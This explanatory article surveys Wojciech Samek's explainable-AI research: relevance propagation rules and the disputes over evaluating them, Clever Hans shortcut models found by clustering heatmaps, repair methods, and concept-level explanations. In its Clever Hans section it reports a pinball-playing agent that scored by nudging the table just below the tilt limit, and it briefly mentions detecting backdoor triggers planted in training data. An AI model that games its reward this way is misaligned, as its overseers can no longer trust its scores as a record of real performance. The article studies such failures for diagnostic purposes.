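# Wojciech Samek on explainable AI, layer-wise relevance propagation and Clever Hans models

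## Who is Wojciech Samek, and how does layer-wise relevance propagation work?

Wojciech Samek is a computer scientist in Berlin who works on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods that show why a model gives its outputs. He is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and, according to his page at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), jointly heads the AI department of that applied research institute. With several colleagues he developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a model's output backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs.

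Samek came to explainable AI from research on brain signals. *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments* (Samek, 2014), his doctoral thesis at TU Berlin, dealt with electrical recordings from the scalp, which brain-computer interfaces turn into commands for a machine. The usual filters for these recordings make errors when artifacts contaminate the signal or its statistics drift, so Samek developed more robust ones. Since 2014 he has built up the machine learning group at Fraunhofer HHI, which became a department in 2021. He became a professor at TU Berlin on 1 May 2022, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022). He also works on federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data, and on compressing neural networks.

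### Dividing up one prediction

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, which is a number set during training. It adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the bottom layer holds the pixel values and the top layer holds one score per class, such as "rooster". We can inspect every weight, but there are far too many for anyone to work out from them why a particular photograph got a high rooster score.

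LRP explains a prediction by dividing the model's score among the pixels of the photograph. Each pixel's share is called its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it, and a picture of all the shares is called a heatmap. In the rooster example on Samek's page, LRP assigns the relevance to the bird's red comb and wattle. Explaining a single prediction is narrower than describing what the model has learned about roosters in general. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but the wheels can't explain why a model recognised a bicycle whose wheels are out of sight.

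*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* introduced LRP in 2015 for neural networks and an older family of image classifiers. Sebastian Bach, who now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Alexander Binder contributed equally, and Samek was the last of the six authors. They defined LRP by constraints and left open which algorithm should satisfy them. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the output f(x).

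f(x) = sum of relevances in the top hidden layer = … = sum of relevances of the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is its score. It divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's incoming connections, in portions that add up to the original amount. The relevance of a neuron in a lower layer is the sum of the portions it receives from above. Total relevance is therefore conserved from layer to layer, whatever the size of the individual portions.

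That size is the business of a propagation rule, the formula by which LRP divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. The basic rule uses the contributions from the forward calculation. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, then i contributed aᵢwᵢⱼ to j, and it gets back a proportional share of j's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) Rⱼ

A tiny network without biases illustrates the rule. Its inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, its two hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3 and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3, and its output is 2h₁ − h₂ = 3. Going backwards, h₁ contributed 6 to the output and h₂ contributed −3, so those are their relevances. x₁ supplied 2 of the sum in h₁ and x₂ supplied 1, so the 6 splits into 4 and 2. x₁ supplied 4 to the sum in h₂ and x₂ supplied −1, so the −3 splits into −4 and +1. In total, x₁ gets 4 − 4 = 0 and x₂ gets 2 + 1 = 3.

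Multiplying each input by the output's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input, gives the same numbers more quickly. While both hidden neurons are active, the output equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂, so the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, and the products are again 0 and 3. This match is expected. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that LRP in nearly this form equals gradient times input for ReLU networks without biases.

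A different rule counts only positive contributions, so the −3 from h₂ drops out. All 3 units of relevance go to h₁, which passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both rules conserve the output exactly, but x₁ gets two thirds of it under this rule and nothing under the previous one.

Bach and colleagues wrote that a decomposition that satisfies conservation is "neither unique" nor sure to mean anything, and they gave their own counterexample. It divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, even for inputs that counted against it.

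### Why there are several rules

The basic rule works poorly when positive and negative contributions to a neuron almost cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the portions become very large. For example, contributions of 100 and −99 turn one unit of relevance into portions of +100 and −99. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator. A little relevance is lost, so conservation holds only approximately.

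Another family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives them weights α and β, with α − β = 1 so that conservation stays exact. Samek, Montavon and colleagues report in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) that setting α = 2 and β = 1 yields sharp heatmaps that still show contrary evidence. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. A gamma rule lies between the basic and positive-only rules. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged.

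The 2016 paper also states that no one rule suits all models and data, and practitioners usually mix rules within a single network. One reason is that input ranges differ. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, whereas pixel values are bounded above and below and may be negative after the usual rescaling. Another is that the basic rule amounts to gradient times input in ReLU networks, and gradients in deep ones fluctuate so much that they resemble noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a typical recipe for VGG-16, a well-known image network. They use the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers, a gamma rule in the convolutional layers (where each neuron covers a small patch), with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 across the layers, and a special rule for the pixels.

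Grégoire Montavon, working with Bach, Binder, Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, derived some of the rules mathematically in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). This gave a justification for rules that can look as if they were tuned to produce attractive pictures. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight-line formula around a reference point. A suitable reference point is hard to find for a whole deep network, so deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate expansion for each neuron. It picks a root point, which is a nearby setting of the neuron's inputs at which the neuron's relevance is zero. Each input then receives the slope times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point.

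In the small network, the output neuron computes 2h₁ − h₂. Reducing only h₁, the input that contributes positively, from 3 to 1.5 brings the output to zero. Multiplying that change of 1.5 by the weight of 2 gives h₁ all 3 units of relevance, and h₂ gets none because it didn't change. This matches the positive-only rule. Reducing both hidden neurons to zero instead gives them 6 and −3, as under the basic rule. The theory therefore turns the choice of rule into an explicit choice of root point. It doesn't determine which root point is right, and to carry the argument from one layer to the next it has to treat a factor that varies weakly with the inputs as constant.

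### Was it the first?

Fraunhofer's publicity has made large claims for this work. A 2019 press release, idw's *A look inside neural networks*, said that nobody had known exactly how a neural network makes decisions, and that an LRP-based technique offered "a first peek" inside. Fraunhofer's *A look inside neural networks* also presented LRP as the technology that makes AI predictions explainable. Fraunhofer HHI's technical page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, is more careful and calls LRP "a new method", while Samek's own page calls it "a general technique".

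Other methods for explaining a classifier's predictions came before layer-wise relevance propagation, as the 2015 paper's discussion of related work shows. Saliency maps used the gradient to show which pixels a classifier's score is most sensitive to. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's deconvolution method sent a signal backwards through a convolutional network to reveal the image patterns behind a prediction. Even the idea of splitting a prediction into additive shares was older, and the 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues cites examples from 2006 and 2013.

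LRP's claim to generality is stronger. Deconvolution was designed for one type of network, discards negative evidence and has no fixed arithmetical relation to the score. A saliency map shows which changes would make the image more or less of a scooter. On a photograph of a scooter, it highlights patches of empty street because painting something scooter-like there would raise the score. LRP explains the score the image actually got, and it needs no gradient, so it also works where a network's functions have no derivative. Researchers have since extended it to recurrent networks, which process sequences, to graph networks and to regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class. Adapting it to transformers came later and took more work. LRP also takes little computation because it needs only a single backward pass, which is one reason why Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026),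 in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, credit it with making the analysis of whole datasets possible.

### Checking a heatmap by destroying the image

If conservation can't choose between 0 and 3 on the one hand and 2 and 1 on the other, something outside the method has to. The obvious thing is to remove an input and see what happens. In the small network, setting x₂ to zero takes the output from 3 to 0. Setting x₁ to zero takes it from 3 to 2. Removal therefore ranks x₂ first, as the basic rule does and the positive-only rule does not. (The drops of 1 and 3 still differ from the basic rule's 0 and 3, because removing x₁ switches h₂ off.)

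Pixel-flipping applies the same idea to images. It is a test of faithfulness, that is, of how well an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, a paper that reached its journal in 2017, proceeded as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the model predicts.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
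3. Replace the most relevant square with random values and record how far the score has fallen.
4. Go on to the next square, up to 100 of them, which together make up 15.7 per cent of the image.
5. Average the drop over all steps and all images.

The better the ranking, the sooner the score falls and the larger the average drop. They ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, ImageNet (objects), SUN397 and MIT Places (both scenes), and repeated the random replacement ten times. LRP outperformed both deconvolution, its closest competitor, and gradient-based sensitivity on all three. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order of squares. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the rule with α = 2, though neither had been tuned.

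This is decent evidence that LRP outperformed the two best-known methods of its day, but it comes from LRP's developers. Both they and their critics acknowledge a flaw in the test. A photograph with squares of random colour in it is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input and not the loss of evidence. Other versions of the test blur the squares or retrain the model. Anna Hedström and colleagues later released Quantus, a software toolkit for running such evaluations of explanations.

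### The randomisation dispute

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, which replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputes the heatmap each time. The model's decisions soon become worthless, so an explanation of them should change. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it moves backward through the model, produced nearly the same heatmap however much of the model they had randomized. They pointed out that an edge detector also produces plausible-looking heatmaps without using any model. They did not test the positive-only rule.

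Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested the positive-only rule in *When Explanations Lie*, and it failed. In one example, they computed separate heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image and got almost identical pictures. They explain that the rule multiplies the relevances in each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any vector into a multiple of the same fixed vector. The top layers, which decide between cat and spaniel, then affect only the size of that multiple, and scaling the heatmap for display removes it.

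The small network is too shallow for that convergence, but it shows how much the positive-only rule leaves out. If the output weight of h₂ changes from −1 to −0.5, the output rises to 4.5 and the basic rule's relevances move from 0 and 3 to 2 and 2.5. The positive-only relevances become 3 and 1.5, still in a two-to-one ratio.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, another standard image network, using 200 images. They fed in random relevance vectors at the top and compared the resulting vectors at the bottom. For deep Taylor decomposition and for the rules with α = 1 and α = 2, the resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction. This did not happen with the basic rule, as expected for a method equivalent to gradient times input. Mixing rules helped only partly. On VGG-16 the top layers could make regions of the heatmap brighter or dimmer but could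 not bring out different details, and on ResNet-50 the problem remained. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because standard test images mostly show one object, so nobody saw what happens when two classes compete. They also acknowledge that for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, local detail may be all that matters.

Binder and colleagues, a group that includes Samek, Lapuschkin, Montavon and Müller, replied with two objections to using the randomisation test to rank methods. First, the test's similarity score favours noise. A heatmap of random dots, redrawn each time, gets a nearly ideal result but explains nothing. Second, randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no upper weights can make the lake relevant, so a faithful heatmap has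 to stay partly the same. In ResNet-type networks, shortcuts also carry activations around a layer unchanged, and after the group randomised a single layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the old ones.

They then ran an occlusion test with blurred patches on 1,000 images and three networks. Several LRP variants and guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a chosen baseline.

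The reply succeeds against using randomisation to rank methods, and it has independent support. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), built tasks with several objects per image and found that guided backpropagation passed, so the verdict depends on the data as well as the method. But Binder and colleagues concede that randomisation remains valid as a yes-or-no check, and their argument does not answer the example of the cat and the spaniel, which involved no randomisation. Guided backpropagation hardly reacts to the top layers yet scores well when patches are removed, so occlusion may partly reward a heatmap for finding the main object, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The positive-only rule, used throughout a deep network, still looks like a poor guide to why a model chose one class over another. The case against the basic rule and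 careful mixtures of rules is much weaker.

Researchers have recently shifted from ranking methods to studying what each one measures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats the randomisation criticism but proposes interpreting such heatmaps as showing the input information that goes into a decision, rather than scores for each pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the known failures of heatmap methods to people using them for questions they weren't designed to answer.

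Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a classic model of chaos with three equations. Because the equations are known, they could calculate reference explanations without the network. Seven methods fell into three groups: plain gradients; gradient times input together with LRP; and integrated gradients together with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the others. The methods in the last two groups attribute shares to inputs. Except for the positive-only variant of LRP, their estimates of the size of each influence correlated closely with the reference for their own group (0.86 to 0.99) and poorly with the reference for the other (0.19 to 0.33). The choice of rule within LRP also mattered. The epsilon and gamma variants correlated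 at 0.95 with gradient times input, but the positive-only variant correlated at 0.68, even though it used the positive-only rule in just one layer. A network with three inputs is weak evidence about image classifiers with dozens of layers. For forecasting, though, Higgs and colleagues conclude that a rule favouring positive contributions may suit a search for what drives a heatwave but gives a distorted explanation where opposing forces balance.

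## What is a Clever Hans model, and can one be found and repaired?

A Clever Hans model gives right answers by relying on a feature that only happens to accompany them in its data. The name comes from a horse in Berlin who became famous in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 an investigation showed that he was reading the questioner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) is among the papers that apply the name to machine learning.

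Developers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training. This detects ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A Clever Hans model still scores well if the held-back images come from the same collection and contain the same accidental feature. Its accuracy falls only when someone uses it on images without that feature.

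In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) produced both faults in one network. They trained it to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in tint. In the training data, 98 per cent of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancerous ones from the other. The network classified 99 per cent of held-back images with the same imbalance correctly, but only 55.3 per cent of images in a test set where tint and diagnosis were unrelated. It had also memorised the few exceptions in its training data. It classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy on new images of the same kind fell as low as 9.2 per cent.

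### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Samek and others reported it in 2016, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues analysed it at greater length in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They compared a deep neural network, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that condenses small patches of an image into statistics and passes these to a linear model.

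The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network scored about the same on horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60 per cent. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. But in the LRP heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag there, because they came from the same online photo library. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

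When the group then cut the tag out of some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision weakened, and in one example the classifier no longer recognised the horse at all. The deep network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps that prompted them, because they show the dependence on the tag directly, regardless of the disputes about LRP.

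In hindsight, the Fisher vector classifier's score of 80.45 per cent on horses was suspiciously high, since it scored only 47.60 on cows, 49.58 on sheep and 42.28 on dogs. The tag can't explain all of that difference, because most horse pictures had none. But many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

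Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector method computes separate statistics for eight areas of each image, so it can easily learn to rely on something in a particular corner. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet's zebras and sorrel horses what such animals look like. But it still relied heavily on the surroundings to recognize chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together.

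The 2019 paper also describes a network that only loosely fits the term "Clever Hans". The network had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do, but its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. It steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, sending it through one switch exactly four times to earn an extra ball and then moving it to another switch where it could keep scoring. The nudges stayed just below the level at which the game registers a tilt, but on a real table a few strong shoves would have ended the turn.

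This network maximised the score, which its training rewarded, and was not misled by an accidental feature of a dataset, so "loophole" is a better description than "Clever Hans". It resembles a Clever Hans model in that the researchers could not tell from its high score how it had earned it. These heatmaps used the positive-only rule, which has done badly in critics' tests, but the recorded games confirm the nudging.

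### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

Finding a copyright tag requires someone to look at the right heatmap, and a large dataset produces too many to inspect. Searching a network's activations for odd images doesn't solve the problem either. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one collection and tried a method designed to detect backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in mislabelled training images. The method identified the backdoored images perfectly but did hardly better than chance on the patched aeroplanes, probably because a Clever Hans feature appears alongside real evidence for the class, so the affected images don't stand out.

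Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps so that a person has to examine only a few groups. It first computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks them all to the same small size. For the PASCAL images, this was a 20 × 20 grid in which each number was the total relevance of one region. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

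SpRAy then links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. A matrix W records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal. Their difference is called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, which are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, show how many groups the heatmaps form. If the groups are completely separate, L has exactly one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of the zeros become small positive numbers. The jump from these to the clearly larger eigenvalues that follow is called an eigengap.

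Suppose there are four heatmaps in two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The gap still comes after the second value, so there are still two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person looks at what the members have in common. (The experiments used a rescaled L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

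For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- the tag in wide pictures

Clustering the photographs themselves revealed no such groups, and neither did clustering the deep network's heatmaps for horses.

But the deep network had its own shortcut in the aeroplane class. The network accepted only square images, so the group had padded rectangular photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For a plane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the picture. SpRAy isolated a cluster of heatmaps with strong relevance on those bands. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

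They checked the finding by filling the borders in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. On pictures without aeroplanes, borders in a suitable plain colour made the network more likely to answer "aeroplane", especially when they lay at the top and bottom. The shortcut was probably minor, because most of the network's relevance for this class still fell on the planes. Still, it shows that the model that had looked sound in the horse comparison also had the fault.

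Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. That is too many to compare their eigenvalues by eye, so they ranked the classes by how cleanly each class's heatmaps separated into clusters. The clusters led them to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters printed across cartons, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. Such artifacts can spread to other tasks because developers often start from networks trained on ImageNet.

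The ranking is better at flagging problems than at ruling them out. When the group inspected 103 classes by hand, the score was a good guide among the 20 highest-ranked classes but close to useless among the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. The group also trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with a fifth of the examples of one digit coloured. SpRAy identified most of the networks that had learned to use the colour. It found no problem with the network trained with some 8s coloured, although that network performed badly when all the test digits were coloured.

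### Removing the feature

The simplest repair is to delete the affected images and retrain the model, but that loses the useful information in them. Anders and colleagues instead proposed two forms of Class Artifact Compensation.

The augmentative form adds the artifact to images of other classes and continues the training. Once cars and cats have copyright tags as often as horses do, a tag no longer helps to identify a horse. The projective form needs no further training. It represents the artifact as a direction v among the activations of one layer, which it finds by training a linear classifier to separate images with the artifact from images without it. It then adjusts the activations a of every image that passes through the network:

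h(a) = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

Here v has length one and z is the average activation of clean images. The formula replaces the part of a that lies along v with the clean average and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a layer has two neurons, v points along the second, and the clean average for that neuron is 1, then activations of (5, 4) become (5, 1). The formula also removes any legitimate information that lies along v.

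Measuring whether a repair has worked is difficult because the shortcut helps models on the ordinary test set, so a successful repair may lower their score. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested their models with the artifact added to every image. In the experiment with coloured digits, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10 per cent on these images. After augmentative repair, it rose almost to the roughly 99 per cent they scored on ordinary test data.

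On ImageNet, the repair had mixed results when the group added artifacts to the images themselves. It clearly helped with the characters on cartons and with a jigsaw pattern that covered whole pictures, where accuracy recovered to about 50 per cent, but it made almost no difference for garbage trucks. The gains were much larger when the group added the artifact to the network's internal activations, but those tests are partly circular because they introduced it through the same direction v that the repair had used. They show that the network had learned to ignore v, which may or may not match the artifact. The group checked the match with heatmaps and found it was poor for a coloured pattern on ocarinas.

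The projective form worked well on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Coloured plasters appear there only beside one kind of benign mole, so a model could learn to use a plaster as evidence that a lesion is harmless. Adding the plaster direction at one layer cut the model's average probability for the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96. This test has the same circularity, and most of its images came from the model's training data.

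A test on photographs of faces was less encouraging. The network had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign that a person was male. Applying the projection in a late layer corrected 3.1 per cent of the network's errors on women, but made it misclassify 0.9 per cent of the women it had previously classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because the network had already been right about 94 per cent of the time. The group had learned the collar direction from pictures of men only, and in pictures of women that direction sometimes matched long hair or a pearl necklace.

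### An attempt to reproduce the results

Delzer and Bender tested this programme under harder conditions. They trained one network on each of nine datasets, drawn from five image collections, four of which came in two versions. Eight of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the accidental feature was so closely tied to the class that the rarest combination of the two had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth was a small collection of ovarian follicle images, in which size naturally correlates with maturity.

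They compared five repairs. Two do not use explanations: Deep Feature Reweighting retrains a network's last layer on a balanced set, and Group DRO gives extra weight to the groups with the worst errors. The three that use explanations are projective compensation, a successor called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation continues training with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to v. CFKD alters images slightly until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data under its old label.

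All but CFKD need to know which images contain the accidental feature. Delzer and Bender supplied the true labels in one round and labels from SpRAy in another. Their main measure was the accuracy within each combination of class and feature, averaged over the four combinations. Averaging their published scores over the datasets gives these percentages:

| Repair | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | The same five, SpRAy labels |
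|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Projective compensation | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| Right Reason compensation | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (needs no such labels) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The repairs based on explanations did better overall, and CFKD was the best on six of the nine datasets. The one clear exception was a version of the tissue images, where CFKD and Right Reason compensation brought no improvement, while Deep Feature Reweighting raised the score from 75.4 to 81.8.

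The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to the methods without explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting works best with fresh data, but here it had to reuse training images, and on most datasets it got only 32. On the follicles it had 372 and scored 82.7, close to CFKD's 83.9 and ahead of both forms of compensation. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. CFKD had a teacher trained on balanced data, as a stand-in for a human expert. The test was not run by outsiders, since Bender is one of CFKD's developers and both researchers belong to the machine learning group at TU Berlin where Müller and Anders also worked.

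On four of the nine datasets, SpRAy didn't produce labels good enough to use. One difficulty was that some accidental features are complex. A person's gender, for example, shows in many small details of a face, and the heatmaps for it didn't fall into clear clusters. Some of the successes took extensive tuning by people who already knew what they were looking for, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat them. The last column of the table is therefore closer to a best case than to what a practitioner should expect.

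Choosing the settings for a repair was also unreliable, because when a group has two validation images, one mistake moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. This probably explains some odd results, such as Right Reason compensation scoring 86.8 with SpRAy's imperfect labels but 79.6 with the true labels on the same dataset.

### Who decides what counts as cheating?

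None of these methods can determine that a feature is illegitimate. SpRAy shows that a model treats some images differently from others, and a person has to judge whether the difference matters. In ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary examples, and the suspicious one, in which the relevance lay on bare male torsos, came third. Anders and colleagues accept that the final decision needs human judgement and often expert knowledge. A layperson could spot the copyright tag, but it takes a biologist to know that a follicle's size isn't a valid sign of its maturity.

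This is a serious objection to any claim that the process is automatic, but less so to the claim that it is useful, since judging four clusters is much easier than reading thousands of heatmaps. The harder problem is that experts can be wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues also hope that explanations will teach scientists something new, such as which parts of a gene sequence matter. An unexpected feature could then be either a discovery or a fault, and an expert who removes every surprising feature will remove the discoveries too.

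One way to settle such cases is to check whether the feature would still accompany the right answer where people intend to use the model. Water, for example, is a fairly good sign of a boat at sea but a poor one in a dry dock. People can check this with data from the intended setting, but such data is often scarce for the small medical collections that most need checking. With CFKD, the expert only has to say what an altered picture shows, not name the feature the model wrongly relied on.

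## How did his group move from marking pixels to identifying concepts?

It is hard to name the feature a model relies on, partly because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the model detected there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted American woodpecker. The heatmap is strongest on the bird's head, especially on the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the feathers added. Comparing heatmaps across bird species doesn't help either, because they almost always highlight the head or upper body.

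The paper, published in a journal in 2023, introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that follows only the relevance passing through chosen neurons. A concept here is a pattern people can recognise, such as fur, that part of a model responds to.

### Following one concept at a time

The neurons of a convolutional layer form channels. All neurons in a channel look for the same pattern, each in a different place, so CRP usually treats a channel as one concept. It runs LRP backwards from the output to the layer of interest, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. In the formula this adds a single switch to the basic rule:

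Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) δⱼ Rⱼ

Here δⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen concept and 0 otherwise.

In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, following only h₁ gives x₁ and x₂ relevances of 4 and 2, and following only h₂ gives them −4 and 1. The ordinary heatmap is the sum of the two, so its 0 for x₁ hides two large contributions that cancel. The relevances in each concept's heatmap add up to its total share of the output, 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂.

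This still doesn't show what a channel responds to. Researchers usually find out by collecting the images that activate it most strongly, but a channel can respond strongly to something that later layers don't use. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, which they call relevance maximization, and show only the parts that the concept's heatmap marks.

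For the Northern Flicker, the single heatmap splits into several. Two channels for dots highlight the torso, channels for a red spot and for black eyes highlight the head, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes highlights the wings. The dots contribute most to the prediction. The red-spot channel also highlights a streak of red in the tail feathers. The researchers named the channels based on their interpretation of the example images.

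Separating the channels also shows how a network uses patterns that look alike. Four channels in one network responded to buttons and keys. When the picture showed a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the right answer and a channel for laptop keys counted against it. With a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

CRP also helped to trace a Clever Hans feature across classes. One network recognised a safe partly by a watermark, which it detected using channel 361. The same channel contributed to its predictions for whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures had similar watermarks. But the channel also helped to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would damage legitimate decisions as well.

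In a user study, 25 people per method looked at explanations of predictions by two networks, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. They had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction. With CRP, they recognised its influence in 89.1 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, came second with 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Integrated gradients gave 53.7 and 49.7 per cent, about as good as guessing, yet the people who used it were the most confident.

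That is good evidence that concept explanations help people with this task, though the participants knew which artifact to look for. They also blamed the border more than a quarter of the time when it had no influence, and they rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. The group is still looking for ways to measure legibility. In *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that a heatmap's shape and internal organisation affect how people perceive it.

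### Getting relevance through a transformer

These experiments used convolutional networks, whereas language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the values by these weights and adds up the results.

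LRP's older rules assume fixed weights, but attention weights are activations, computed anew for each text. In 2022, Ameen Ali and others extended LRP by treating attention weights as constants. This assigns all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys that determine which tokens the model attends to.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights. It needs a separate rule for each of three operations.

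When the layer multiplies two activations, such as an attention weight and a value, each gets half of the product's relevance, because the product would be zero if either were zero.

The softmax is harder because it has an output even when all its inputs are zero: it gives every token the same weight. AttnLRP treats that part as a hidden bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rⱼ the relevance arriving at weight j, the score receives

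xᵢ ( Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ )

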